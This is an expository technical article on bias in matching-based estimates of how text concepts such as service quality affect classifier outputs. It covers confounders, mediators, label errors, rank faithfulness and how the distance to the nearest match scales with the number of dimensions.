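# Bias in matching estimates of concept effects when matched texts differ in more than the target concept

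## Concept effects and matched texts

A text classifier is a program that reads a text and returns a label or a score, such as a star rating for a restaurant review. People who build or audit classifiers often want to know how much a recognizable property of the text, such as good service or a job applicant's gender, affects that score. One way to estimate this is matching, which pairs each text that has the property with a similar text that lacks it and compares the classifier's outputs. Statisticians have matched people this way since the first half of the twentieth century, for example to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. Texts are harder to match because two reviews that differ in service nearly always differ in something else that also affects the classifier's output. These leftover differences are called residual imbalance, and the systematic error they cause in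 the estimate is called matching bias.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives five stars to the review "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter," and we want to know what it would have returned had the service been bad. Service is here the target concept, the property whose effect we want to estimate. The review as it would have read after bad service is the counterfactual text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) pairs this toy review with "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." If that is the right counterfactual text, the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts is the concept effect for this one review.

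### The average and the individual effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the average version its name and its formula. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0),

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(X) is the classifier's output on an input X, and E is the average over the inputs that some process generates. The expression do(C = 1) means intervening in that process to set the concept, rather than selecting inputs where it happens to occur. Goyal and colleagues, who worked with images, illustrate the difference with photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together, with a correlation of 0.8. A bicycle detector whose output doesn't depend on cars would still give photographs with cars higher scores on average, because more of them contain bicycles. Editing the cars out would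 barely change the scores, so the CaCE of cars is close to zero.

The individual version, ICaCE, comes from Abraham and colleagues. For an observed text x in which the concept has the value c, the effect of changing it to c′ is

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

where u is the state of affairs behind the text: this diner, this restaurant, this evening. The last term is known. The term before it is still an average, because the same diner could have described the same altered evening in more than one way. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, hold the background noise fixed as well. They can do so because a language model writes their texts from a process they specified themselves, with no randomness in its choice of words, so the average shrinks to a single text and the effect is exact. Nobody has such control over reviews that real diners wrote.

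Many classifiers return a probability for each class, so the effect is a list of differences. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the original text and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for the counterfactual, the effect is −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) adds up the absolute values of these differences to get one number, here 0.6, which loses the direction of the effect.

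A review "without good service" can be one that complains about the service or one that doesn't mention it. Abraham and colleagues, who had paid writers edit real reviews one aspect at a time, measured both cases on a fine-tuned BERT model, a fairly small language model. Changing service from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars on average, while changing it from positive to unmentioned lowered the rating by only 0.45. Reports of an effect should therefore specify both values being compared. Human ratings changed by 0.98 stars when service went from negative to positive. The concept effect measures the classifier's response, which can be larger or smaller than people's.

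### Why the counterfactual text is missing

The diner wrote one review of one evening, so we can't see the review they would have written if the evening had been different. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, describes this general problem, known as the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Each unit either receives the treatment or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. For classifiers, the problem lies in the first of two steps that Goyal and colleagues distinguish. The step from concepts to input happens in the world, and nobody fully understands it, while anyone with access to the classifier can run the step from input to output.

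People can write an approximation of the counterfactual text. Feder and colleagues judged this too slow and costly for large collections, and hard to do at all for some concepts. For example, changing the politician an article is about also changes its topics. Large language models have since made rewriting much easier. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted one to change the target concept while holding the confounding concepts fixed. The rewritten texts gave more accurate effect estimates than any of the matching methods they tried on ordinary candidate texts. They still wanted an alternative, because generating the texts was slow and expensive, and sending data to outside servers raised privacy concerns. Matching, which was up to 1,000 times faster, replaces the counterfactual text with a match,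 a real text that has the other value of the target concept.

### The matching procedure

1. Label the target concept. An annotator, a word list or a trained predictor marks each review as reporting good or bad service. For a good-service review, the candidate set is the collection of bad-service reviews from which its match may come.
2. Choose the covariates, the measured properties other than the target concept on which to compare texts. They may be labels for food and ambiance, the length, or the coordinates of an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018), in *Matching with Text Data*, break this choice into a representation of the text and a distance between representations.
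3. Find the nearest candidate. Gat and colleagues take the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to that of the original text, meaning the smallest angle between the two.
4. Run the classifier on the text and on its match, and subtract.
5. Average the differences over all the texts.

Stuart recommends comparing the covariates of the two matched groups before subtracting their outcomes, and matching again if the covariates are still far apart. Analysts should not use the outcomes at this stage, because they could keep rematching until they get the answer they want. This rule is easy to break when the outcomes are a classifier's outputs, since analysts can run the classifier at any time.

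In a toy example, Gat and colleagues start from the review with the rude waiter and look for a match with good service. The match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." It has the same concept values as the counterfactual text, with food, service and ambiance all positive and noise unmentioned. But it mentions pizza instead of lobster, says "great" instead of "excellent", and leaves out the friendly waiter. These differences are also part of the classifier's input and can affect its prediction.

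Instead of using a single match, an analyst can average the outputs of the K nearest candidates before subtracting. According to Stuart, this generally adds bias to the estimate, because the second, third and fourth matches are by definition further from the original than the first, but using more texts reduces its variance.

The final average also depends on whose effect it is. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, write out both versions as a way of filling in missing outcomes. In the notation used here, let f̂(0) be the average output of a text's K matches without the concept. The effect on texts that have the concept, of which there are N₁, is

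(1/N₁) × the sum of [f(x) − f̂(0)] over those N₁ texts

To estimate the effect on all N texts, the analyst also matches each text without the concept to texts that have it, then averages all N differences ("with" minus "without"). The result can differ from the effect on texts that have the concept. For example, if good service adds little to a review that already raves about the food, and good-service reviews tend to rave about the food, the effect on good-service reviews will be smaller than the effect on all reviews. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) draws the same distinction for features that researchers remove from a classifier's internal state.

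Both versions allow the same text to be matched many times. This makes the matches closer, but the estimate can end up depending on only a handful of texts, so Stuart recommends tracking how often each text is used.

### Confounders, mediators and overlap

Which covariates belong in the comparison depends on how the texts were produced. In the causal graph that Gat and colleagues draw for restaurant reviews, roughly, the state of the world on a given evening determines the food, service, ambiance and noise. Those four concepts shape the review, together with unrecorded causes that stand for style, syntax and length. The review alone determines the classifier's output, so a fact about the restaurant that does not affect the text cannot affect the output.

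A confounder is a property that shares a common cause with the target concept and also affects the classifier's output. A well-run restaurant tends to have both good waiters and good cooks, so reviews that praise the service tend to praise the food too. If good-service reviews are compared with bad-service reviews without regard to food, part of the difference in output is due to the food. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) describes the same structure for writing in general, where a writer draws on the property of interest and other, correlated properties to produce a single text.

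A mediator is a property that the target concept itself changes and that then moves the output. If an inattentive waiter lets the food go cold, the diner may complain about the food as well. The total effect of bad service includes that complaint. The direct effect leaves it out. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines a controlled direct effect, in which the mediators M stay at a chosen setting m:

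E[f(X) | do(C = 1, M = m)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0, M = m)]

A property's role depends on which concept is the target. In Feder and colleagues' running example, a classifier scores the sentiment of political news. If the target concept is the use of positive adjectives, the politician under discussion is a confounder, because commentators choose their adjectives to suit the politician. The adjectives become a mediator when the politician is the target concept.

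The usual advice is to match on confounders but not on mediators, unless the goal is to estimate the direct effect. Stuart's more general rule is not to match on anything the treatment may have changed. This can be impossible to follow exactly in restaurant reviews. When service is the treatment, food is a confounder because management affects both, and a mediator because slow service can let a dish go cold. Matching on food therefore removes part of the total effect, but ignoring it leaves the confounding in place. Matching on management quality instead would avoid this problem, but nobody has labelled it.

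The CaCE formula can describe either a direct or a total effect. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can be set without changing the others, so their CaCE is a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through the other concepts. Toker and colleagues use the same formula but let each change affect downstream concepts in the causal graph, so theirs is a total effect. The same matching estimate can therefore look accurate when compared with one of these effects and wrong when compared with the other.

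Matching requires overlap, which means that texts with and without the target concept both occur at every combination of covariates, so the probability of having the concept, given the covariates, is never 0 or 1. For the effect on texts that have the concept, the probability only has to stay below 1. As Mozer and colleagues point out, one group often contains entire types of document that the other lacks, and the richer the representation, the harder it is to find a document that is close on every dimension.

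An embedding that captures everything relevant about a text also captures the target concept, which can leave most texts without a comparable match. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, consider the reviews "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" An embedding of the full text separates them partly by "loved" and "hated", the words that make up the target concept. Neubrander et al. prove that if the best predictor of the concept from the representation has an error rate R, then at most a fraction R/α of the texts have the concept with probability between α and 1 − α, given their representation. With an error rate of 1% and α = 0.1, at most a tenth of the texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

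### Isolated and natural effects

Often nobody knows which properties of a text are confounders and which are mediators. Another pair of definitions avoids the question by dividing the text in two, the target concept and all the rest. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2023), in *Text-Transport*, define the natural effect, in which the rest of the text varies as it usually does with the concept. The isolated effect, which Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, added two years later, holds the rest to one and the same distribution on both sides. Their outcomes are readers' responses. With a classifier in the reader's place, and R for the rest of the text, the definitions become

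natural effect = E[f(X) | C = 1] − E[f(X) | C = 0]

isolated effect = E[f(1, R) − f(0, R)], with R drawn from one distribution P*

The isolated effect is an average over all texts if P* is the distribution of the remaining language in all texts. If P* is instead the distribution in texts that have the concept, the effect is an average over only those texts.

Both quantities are useful. Lin and colleagues chose the natural effect for optimism because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion, and they doubted that its effect without positive emotion would be easy to interpret. But in their later example, machine-written texts with factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and someone deciding which of the two to fix needs to know the separate effect of each.

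The natural effect of a concept on a classifier can be estimated without matching, by averaging the classifier's outputs for each of the two concept values and subtracting one average from the other. It differs from the total effect because it includes the contribution of confounders as well as that of mediators. Matching on everything except the target concept is meant to estimate the isolated effect. Random matching would give the natural effect in expectation, so how far an estimate moves from the natural effect depends on how alike the matched texts are.

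### What is different about a classifier

Statisticians developed matching for studies in which the outcome itself is uncertain. A worker's earnings a year after a training course, for example, depend partly on luck, and nobody can run the year again. A classifier with fixed weights, however, accepts any text and always returns the same output for the same text. A language model that samples its answers does not, but an analyst can read off its probabilities for ratings of one to five stars, as Gat and colleagues did with two Llama 2 models. Measurement noise therefore plays no part, and the analyst lacks only the counterfactual text.

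Two reviews with identical labels for food, service, ambiance and noise can still get different scores, because the labels do not determine the wording. Averaging over more matches reduces this variation to the extent that the effects of their wording cancel out, but rerunning the classifier does not reduce it.

Because researchers can run the classifier on any text, they can also make a check that no one can make on patients or workers. If they put the lobster back into the pizza review, leave every other word alone, and run the classifier again, the change in the score is what the dish contributed to that matched difference.

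## How extra differences become error in the estimate

Putting the lobster back into the pizza review measures one of the differences between two matched texts. To see how all of them enter the estimate, take a good-service review x. Let x₀ be its counterfactual text, the same review after bad service, and let m be its match, a real bad-service review. Then

f(x) − f(m) = [f(x) − f(x₀)] + [f(x₀) − f(m)]

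The first bracket is the concept effect of good service on this review, and the second is the error. Both x₀ and m report bad service, so their outputs can differ only because of their other differences, such as the dish, the wording and the length. The equation holds for every classifier, because it just subtracts f(x₀) and adds it back. But nobody has x₀, so the analyst knows only the left-hand side and can't tell how much of it is error.

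### The terms of the bias

To trace the error to particular properties, suppose the classifier adds up a fixed weight for each property of the text. The average matched difference is then

τ + Σ βⱼ ΔZⱼ + Σ γₖ ΔUₖ + τ (ΔC − 1)

τ is the weight of the target concept, which in this simple classifier is also the concept effect. ΔZⱼ is the average difference in a measured covariate between the texts and their matches, and βⱼ is that covariate's weight. ΔUₖ and γₖ are the corresponding difference and weight for an unmeasured property. The two sums are the matching bias. The last term is the error from wrong labels. ΔC is the share of texts labelled as having the concept that really have it, minus the share of their matches that really have it. With perfect labels, ΔC is 1 and the term disappears.

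Consider an invented classifier with the rule

output = 0.30 + 0.20 × service + 0.25 × food + 0.0005 × words

where service and food are 1 if the review reports them as good and 0 otherwise. An analyst matches good-service texts to bad-service texts, and the matches turn out to have worse food and to be longer.

| Property | Good-service texts | Their matches | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
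|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Good food | 70% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Mean length in words | 80 | 120 | −40 | 0.0005 | −0.02 |
| Matched estimate | | | | | 0.23 |

The estimate is 0.23 and the true effect is 0.20, so the bias is 0.03. A difference causes bias only if the classifier responds to it. If food had no weight in the classifier, the matches' worse food would not bias the estimate.

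The two errors partly cancel, so fixing only one can make the estimate worse. If the analyst finds new matches of equal length but leaves the difference in food unchanged, the texts are more alike, but the estimate rises to 0.25 and the bias grows from 0.03 to 0.05. Equalising food alone would give 0.18, which is slightly too low.

### Why more pairs don't help

Adding more pairs narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias. Suppose that food varies independently within each pair, and that the difference in length has a standard deviation of 60 words. A single matched difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.17. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.196 to 0.264, which includes the true effect of 0.20. With 10,000 pairs, it runs from 0.227 to 0.233, which excludes the true effect.

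Adding pairs that are no closer than the old ones only reduces the noise. A larger candidate set may contain closer matches and so reduce the imbalance, although the improvement is slow when there are many covariates.

The errors for individual texts are much larger than the average suggests. Under the same assumption, food is good in the text and bad in the match for 35% of pairs, and the reverse for 15%. Half of the individual estimates are therefore off by 0.25 because of food alone, which is more than the effect of service. Most of these errors cancel in the average, leaving the 0.05 in the table, but they remain a problem for someone who wants to explain the score of one review.

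### Correlated concepts

Food enters the estimate because it is correlated with service in the reviews and the classifier gives it weight. Training data can produce both the correlation and the weight. If good food goes with high ratings in the training reviews, a classifier trained to predict ratings will probably give food a large weight.

Feder and colleagues changed such a correlation on purpose. They trained sentiment classifiers on film and product reviews and measured how much the class probabilities changed when they removed the adjectives from a text. In the balanced version of the data, the average change was 0.397. In another version, they deleted adjective-rich sentences from negative reviews and adjective-poor sentences from positive ones, so that adjectives were correlated with positive labels. The average change for a classifier trained on that version was 0.634, or 60% more.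 With a milder version of the same manipulation, it was 0.376, close to the balanced result.

Comparing the average outputs on texts with and without the concept, with no matching, gave 0.01 for adjectives in the balanced data, while the reference value was 0.397. These two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them need not all come from confounding. The reference value is the average size of the change on each text, while the group comparison is the size of the difference between the two group averages. Suppose that removing adjectives raises the probability of a positive label by 0.2 in one review and lowers it by 0.2 in another. Summed over both classes, each change has size 0.4, so the reference value is 0.4 but the group comparison gives zero, even with perfect counterfactual texts.

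The group comparison came out too low in seven of the nine experiments. Averaging first can only make the result smaller, so it may explain some or all of those seven. The comparison came out too high in the other two, both on the effect of perceived race, so those errors must come from chance or from other differences between the groups.

### Latent treatments

Political scientists face the same problem when they study how people respond to texts. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) call a property of a text a latent treatment if a researcher can change it only by changing the text. An attack on an opponent in a campaign advertisement is one example. The text also contains unmeasured treatments, which are other properties that affect the reader. Assigning texts to readers at random prevents different kinds of readers from getting different kinds of texts,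 but negative advertisements can still differ from other advertisements in more than negativity.

A classifier takes whatever text the analyst gives it, so selection of readers cannot bias the estimate, but differences among the texts still can. Fong and Grimmer prove that, given their more basic assumptions, comparing average responses gives the right effect if the unmeasured treatments are independent of the measured one or have no effect on the average response. In the decomposition above, the first condition makes ΔU zero and the second makes γ zero.

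In their numerical example, both conditions fail. Advertisements come in two equally common kinds, depending on whether they focus on policy. Negativity lowers turnout from 40% to 35% in one kind and from 50% to 39% in the other, so its average effect is −8 percentage points. But 75% of the negative advertisements belong to the low-turnout kind, compared with a third of the other advertisements. Average turnout is 36% after negative advertisements and 46.7% after the others, so comparing the two groups gives an estimate of −10.7 points.

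The example also differs from a classifier with fixed weights because negativity has a different effect in each kind of advertisement. The bias of the same estimate therefore depends on which effect the analyst wants. Averaged over all advertisements, the effect is −8 points and the bias is −2.7. Averaged over only the negative ones, which are mostly of the kind where negativity matters less, the effect is −6.5 points and the bias is −4.2.

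Sometimes another property changes every time the target concept does, which Fong and Grimmer call aliasing. In one experiment they discuss, people received either an appeal to their ethnic or community identity or a message about recycling. Only the identity message also urged people to vote and mentioned the month of the election, so researchers can't separate the effect of the identity appeal from that of the reminders, even after measuring them. Fong and Grimmer found possible aliasing in about two thirds of the 29 survey experiments they reviewed. Matching has the same limit when every bad-service review in the candidate set also complains about the price, because no choice of match can separate the effects of the two complaints.

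Texts have an advantage over patients or workers because every possible confounder is in the text. An analyst can measure any property they think of and include it among the covariates. Since nobody can think of them all, Fong and Grimmer advise starting with properties that are common and likely to affect the outcome. The decomposition supports this advice. If a property occurs in at most 2% of the texts and at most 2% of the matches, its frequency can differ by no more than 0.02 between them. Even with a weight as large as that of food, it would add no more than 0.005 to the bias.

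### Style and length

Reviews with identical concept labels can still differ in style, such as in sarcasm, exclamation marks or the order of their complaints. These differences bias the estimate if style is correlated with service, the target concept, and otherwise add only noise. For example, annoyed diners may write longer reviews than contented ones, or regular customers may get better service and also write more casually.

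Length is easier to handle than most properties of style because words are easy to count, but its weight in a real classifier is hard to interpret. The 0.0005 per word in the invented example stands for whatever longer reviews tend to contain, such as more detail, more qualifications or a second dish. Two 100-word reviews can still differ in all of these, so matching on length removes only the part of the difference that correlates with word count. The rest becomes part of the unmeasured bias.

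### Wrong concept labels

The analyst usually gets the labels from a predictor, because paying people to label a large candidate set is expensive. Errors in the target concept's labels pull the estimate towards zero if they are unrelated to everything else. Suppose 10% of the texts labelled good-service really report bad service, and 10% of their matches report good service. The true difference in service is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 instead of 1, and service contributes 0.16 instead of 0.20. If food and length differ as before, the estimate is 0.16 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.19. This happens to be closer to the true effect of 0.20 than the 0.23 that correct labels gave, so an accurate estimate doesn't prove that the labels are correct.

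Mislabeling the other concepts causes a different problem, because two texts can have the same labels but still differ in those concepts. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) matched restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a dataset built by Abraham and colleagues. For each review, they took a human-edited counterfactual and randomly picked a real review with the same labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. Many reviews had no human labels for some concepts, so they trained a small network for each concept to predict them, with an average accuracy of 68%. If their errors are independent, the networks would label all three non-target concepts correctly in only about 31% of reviews (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68). The share would be higher if the errors cluster in a few difficult reviews.

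Even fairly accurate labels can leave a large imbalance. Suppose that food is good in 70% of good-service reviews and 30% of bad-service reviews, and that a predictor labels food correctly 87% of the time in both groups. The analyst matches every good-service review to a bad-service review with the same food label. A "good food" label is right 94% of the time among good-service reviews, but only 74% of the time among bad-service reviews, where good food is less common. As a result, food is good in about 50% of the matched bad-service reviews, compared with 70% of the good-service reviews. This is the same imbalance as in the worked example, and it remains even though the food labels agree in every pair. If the labels were right only 68% of the time, food would be good in 34% of the matches, so matching would barely improve on the 30% found in bad-service reviews overall.

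Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, correct for wrong treatment labels by treating a predicted label as a noisy measurement of the true one. Suppose a predictor marks 90% of good-service reviews and 10% of bad-service reviews as good. If it marks 58% of all reviews as good, the true share t of good-service reviews must satisfy 0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.58, so t is 60%. They apply this kind of correction separately for every combination of confounder and outcome, using error rates estimated from a smaller set of texts with true labels, and then compute the effect from the corrected shares.

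They tested the method on simulated data and on Yelp reviews, where the treatment was a positive rating and the outcome was whether other users marked the review as useful. They hid the true ratings, predicted them from the text, and found that the corrected analysis gave better estimates than naive analyses did. The outcome in that test was a human response. When the outcome is a classifier's output instead, the classifier and the label predictor work from the same text and may make the same mistakes. For a review that begins "Great service, if you enjoy waiting an hour for water", the label predictor could report good service and the classifier could give a high rating. One overall error rate would miss this, which is a reason to estimate the rates separately for high and low outputs. The method also corrects only an average and doesn't find a better match for any particular review.

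*Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) found in its experiments that higher classification accuracy did not reliably go with lower error in the estimated effect. One method it tested was propensity score matching, which makes the groups with and without the target concept comparable by pairing texts with the same predicted probability of having it. A predictor that recognised the concept with certainty would leave no texts to pair, because the two groups' probabilities would not overlap.

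### When an extra difference belongs to the answer

So far every extra difference has counted as error, which is correct when estimating the direct effect. An estimate of the total effect should include differences that the target concept causes.

In the worked example, the share of texts with good food is 20 percentage points higher among the good-service texts than among their matches. Suppose that good service itself causes 8 of these points, and that good management, which improves both service and food, accounts for the other 12. The total effect of good service is then 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.22, assuming that service doesn't affect length. The estimate of 0.23 is 0.03 above the direct effect of 0.20 but only 0.01 above the total effect. If the analyst removes the whole food difference, the estimate drops to 0.18, which is 0.02 below the direct effect and 0.04 below the total effect.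 The analyst can't tell from the 20-point difference alone how much of it good service caused.

Gat and colleagues describe a medical case in which a classifier suggests diagnoses from a patient's written message, and a doctor wants to know how the patient's cough affects those suggestions. One disease causes both coughing and loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounder. A heavy cough can also cause a sore throat, which makes the sore throat a mediator. To estimate the direct effect, messages with and without a cough should be matched on both of the other symptoms. To estimate the total effect, they should be matched on loss of taste, but may differ in sore throat to the extent that coughing caused the difference. A second disease in the example can also cause a sore throat. If that disease is more common among the matches, the difference in sore throat it causes is a source of error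 for both effects.

Fong and Grimmer give similar advice about the tone of campaign advertisements. They would not adjust for negative tone, because they regard it as a consequence of making a negative advertisement and therefore as part of the treatment. Someone who wants to know how a classifier responds to the attack itself, apart from its tone, needs the direct effect and would have to adjust for tone.

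### Does matching at least rank concepts correctly?

An auditor may not need exact effects. Finding out whether a hiring model responds more to gender than to experience only requires ranking the two effects correctly. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if, on average over datasets, it gives one concept change a higher estimate than another exactly when the first has the higher true effect. They prove that methods based on approximated counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and they count matched texts as approximated counterfactuals.

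The proof depends on how they define an approximated counterfactual. In the notation used here, the text m that stands in for the counterfactual text x₀ must satisfy

f(m) = f(x₀) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The theorem allows the error ε to be large for any single text but requires it to average zero (E[ε] = 0). The average output on the stand-ins then equals the average output on the true counterfactual texts, so the estimated effects and their order are right on average. But this condition assumes there is no matching bias. In the worked example, the matches have worse food and more words than the counterfactual texts would have, so ε averages −0.03 and the theorem doesn't apply. Averaging over several matches per text reduces the spread of ε, as Gat and colleagues note, but doesn't bring its average to zero.

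Bias can reverse the ranking of two effects. The invented classifier gives food a weight of 0.25 and service a weight of 0.20, so food has the larger effect. The matched estimate for service is 0.23. Suppose the analyst estimates the effect of food from another set of pairs, in which service is balanced but the good-food texts average 80 words and their matches 140. The 60-word difference lowers the estimate for food by 0.03, to 0.22, so service now ranks above food. The order flips when the bias in the estimate of the smaller effect exceeds the bias in the estimate of the larger effect by more than the gap between the true effects. If both estimates have the same bias, the order stays the same, so a correct ranking requires less than the theorem assumes.

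Lemberger and Saillenfest's results include both outcomes. They studied a sentiment classifier that rates reviews from one to five stars, and compared the average effects from their matches with reference effects from human-edited reviews.

| Concept | Negative to positive: reference | Negative to positive: matches | Negative to unmentioned: reference | Negative to unmentioned: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
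| Food | 1.83 | 1.87 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Service | 1.36 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

For changes from negative to positive, the matches overstate all four effects by similar amounts, between 0.04 and 0.10 stars, and rank them correctly even though the labels are wrong a third of the time. For changes from negative to unmentioned, the matches understate the effect of food by 0.32 and overstate the effect of noise by 0.19. These errors differ by 0.51, slightly more than the true gap of 0.47 between the two concepts, so food falls from first place to a tie for last. All four estimates now lie between 0.61 and 0.66, and the clear ranking in the reference effects has disappeared. Their exact order means little because their standard deviations across ten runs are 0.07 to 0.11. The similar estimates would make sense if much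 of each estimate came from something other than the concept in question.

The second half of Gat and colleagues' theorem shows that a method can rank concept effects wrongly if it uses only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of the target concept. For any process that generates texts, they construct a slightly different one with a hidden confounder, together with a new classifier, so that the observed data look the same but the true order of two effects changes. A method that uses only those data gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Gat and colleagues call such methods non-causal and contrast them with matching. But matching is also non-causal by their definition if the analyst picks the nearest text by a ready-made embedding and then subtracts the outputs, because this too uses only texts, outputs and target labels. This form of matching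 ranks concepts reliably only where the extra differences average out or affect the concepts equally.

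## Why close matches are scarce

Adding candidates helps less when there are more covariates. If the analyst matches reviews only on length, having ten times as many candidates cuts the distance to the nearest one by about 90%. With ten covariates, the same increase cuts the distance by only about 20%, because a match has to be close on all ten at once.

### The distance to the nearest candidate

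Picture each text as a point whose coordinates are its k covariates, and draw a ball of radius r around a good-service review. The volume of the ball grows with r to the power k. Among N bad-service candidates, the expected number inside it is about

N × p × V × r^k

where p is the density of candidates near the review and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in k dimensions. The nearest candidate typically lies where this number reaches about 1, so its distance is proportional to N^(−1/k). Halving the distance therefore takes 2^k times as many candidates, which is 16 times for four covariates and 1,024 times for ten. An analyst with 1,000 candidates and ten covariates would need about a million to get matches twice as close.

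Abadie and Imbens prove that the matching bias shrinks at least this fast. Let μ₀(x) be the outcome regression for texts without the concept, meaning the classifier's average output on such texts when their covariates equal x. Matching a text with covariates x to one with covariates m gives an expected error of μ₀(x) − μ₀(m), and the average of these errors is of order N^(−1/k) or smaller. The proof needs several assumptions:

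- Smoothness. The outcome regression changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two points (mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz).
- Overlap. The probability of having the concept stays above some η > 0 and below 1 − η at every combination of covariates.
- Compact support. The covariates vary continuously within a bounded, convex region, and texts are not vanishingly rare anywhere in it.
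- Unconfoundedness. Texts with equal covariates don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the output.
- Random sampling of the texts.

Adding "not" to a sentence can change a text classifier's output abruptly, but this does not necessarily violate smoothness, which concerns the average output over all texts with the same covariates. Unconfoundedness is harder to accept than smoothness. If it fails, the theorem still describes the part of the bias that comes from measured covariates (ΔZ in the earlier decomposition), but the part from unmeasured properties (ΔU) may not shrink at all as the candidate set grows.

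The sampling noise in an average effect shrinks like N^(−1/2). With one covariate, the bias shrinks like 1/N, so the analyst can ignore it in a large sample. With two covariates, the bound on the bias shrinks at the same rate as the noise, so the usual confidence interval is not guaranteed to have its stated coverage. With three or more, the bound shrinks more slowly than the noise. For example, with four covariates, using 16 times as many texts cuts the noise to a quarter but the distance between matched texts only to a half.

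An analyst who wants only the effect on good-service reviews can keep those reviews fixed and collect more candidates. Abadie and Imbens show that the bias becomes negligible relative to the noise if the number of candidates grows faster than the number of good-service reviews to the power k/2, where k is the number of covariates. Doubling the good-service reviews then requires more than 4 times as many candidates with four covariates, and more than 32 times as many with ten. Outcomes for new candidates are easy to get when studying a classifier, because each takes only one run of the model. But the new candidates also need concept labels, and a predictor will get some of those wrong.

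### The bias in one sample and on average

The N^(−1/k) bound applies to the conditional bias, which is the bias given the covariates of the texts in the sample. The average of this bias over all possible samples is usually smaller, of order N^(−2/k). If one match is ten words longer than its review and another is ten words shorter, their errors cancel to a first approximation.

Two parts of the error don't cancel. One arises because matches tend to lie on the side where candidates are more common. The other arises because the outcome regression may curve, so that ten words more and ten words fewer have unequal effects. Both parts grow with the square of the distance, which gives the 2 in N^(−2/k). Even if good service were unrelated to every covariate, so that a plain comparison of group averages had no bias, matching would generally introduce a bias of this order.

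The published theorem is more cautious than the early working paper. In the working paper, *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2002), Abadie and Imbens assumed an outcome regression with three derivatives and gave an exact formula for the expected bias of the average effect over all units. They also wrote that the bias dominates the error once there are three or more covariates. Their final paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2006, needs only the Lipschitz condition for the N^(−1/k) bound. It drops the exact formula for the average effect and states only that the expected bias is not in general of lower order than N^(−2/k). In this version, the bias dominates "if k is large enough".

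The final paper keeps an exact formula for the effect on treated units, provided that their covariates lie strictly inside the range of the candidates' covariates. At the edge, all the candidates are on one side of the treated unit, so the errors can't cancel. Good-service reviews that also rave about the food, the room and the quiet are probably near such an edge, because few diners praise all of these but not the service.

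Newer work shows that the conditional bias can be much smaller than the upper bound of N^(−1/k) if the slope of the outcome regression changes gradually. *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching* (2025) established the faster rate for covariates in a bounded region. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, extended it to unbounded covariates. Under Viel's conditions, the conditional bias shrinks at least as fast as the noise with up to four covariates. It eventually becomes negligible relative to the noise with three covariates, but can stay comparable to it with four.

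Smoothness helps much less with ten covariates. The bias then shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/5), so 1,024 times as many texts reduce it to a quarter. The same increase reduces the noise, and with it the width of the confidence interval, to one thirty-second, so the bias becomes eight times larger relative to the interval.

### How many dimensions an embedding has

The embeddings of the standard BERT model have 768 coordinates. If all of them varied freely, matching on embeddings would be infeasible, because halving the distance to the nearest match would take 2^768 times as many candidates, a number with 232 digits.

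Coordinates that rise and fall together count as one dimension. Suppose twenty coordinates all increase with the reviewer's enthusiasm and otherwise barely change. A match with the right level of enthusiasm is then close on all twenty. Viel proves that the convergence rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the texts really vary, not on the length of the embedding. The result allows for slight noise around the lower-dimensional surface. The matching procedure is the same whatever the surface or its dimension, so the analyst doesn't need to know either.

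Viel defines the dimension by how quickly the share of texts inside a ball grows with its radius, which suggests a rough check on real data. If doubling the radius around a typical review takes in about 16 times as many reviews, the dimension at that scale is about 4, since 2^4 = 16. The scale matters because small differences in wording can look like extra dimensions when the ball is small. The theorem doesn't give the dimension for restaurant reviews, so whether it is low needs to be checked for each embedding and collection of texts.

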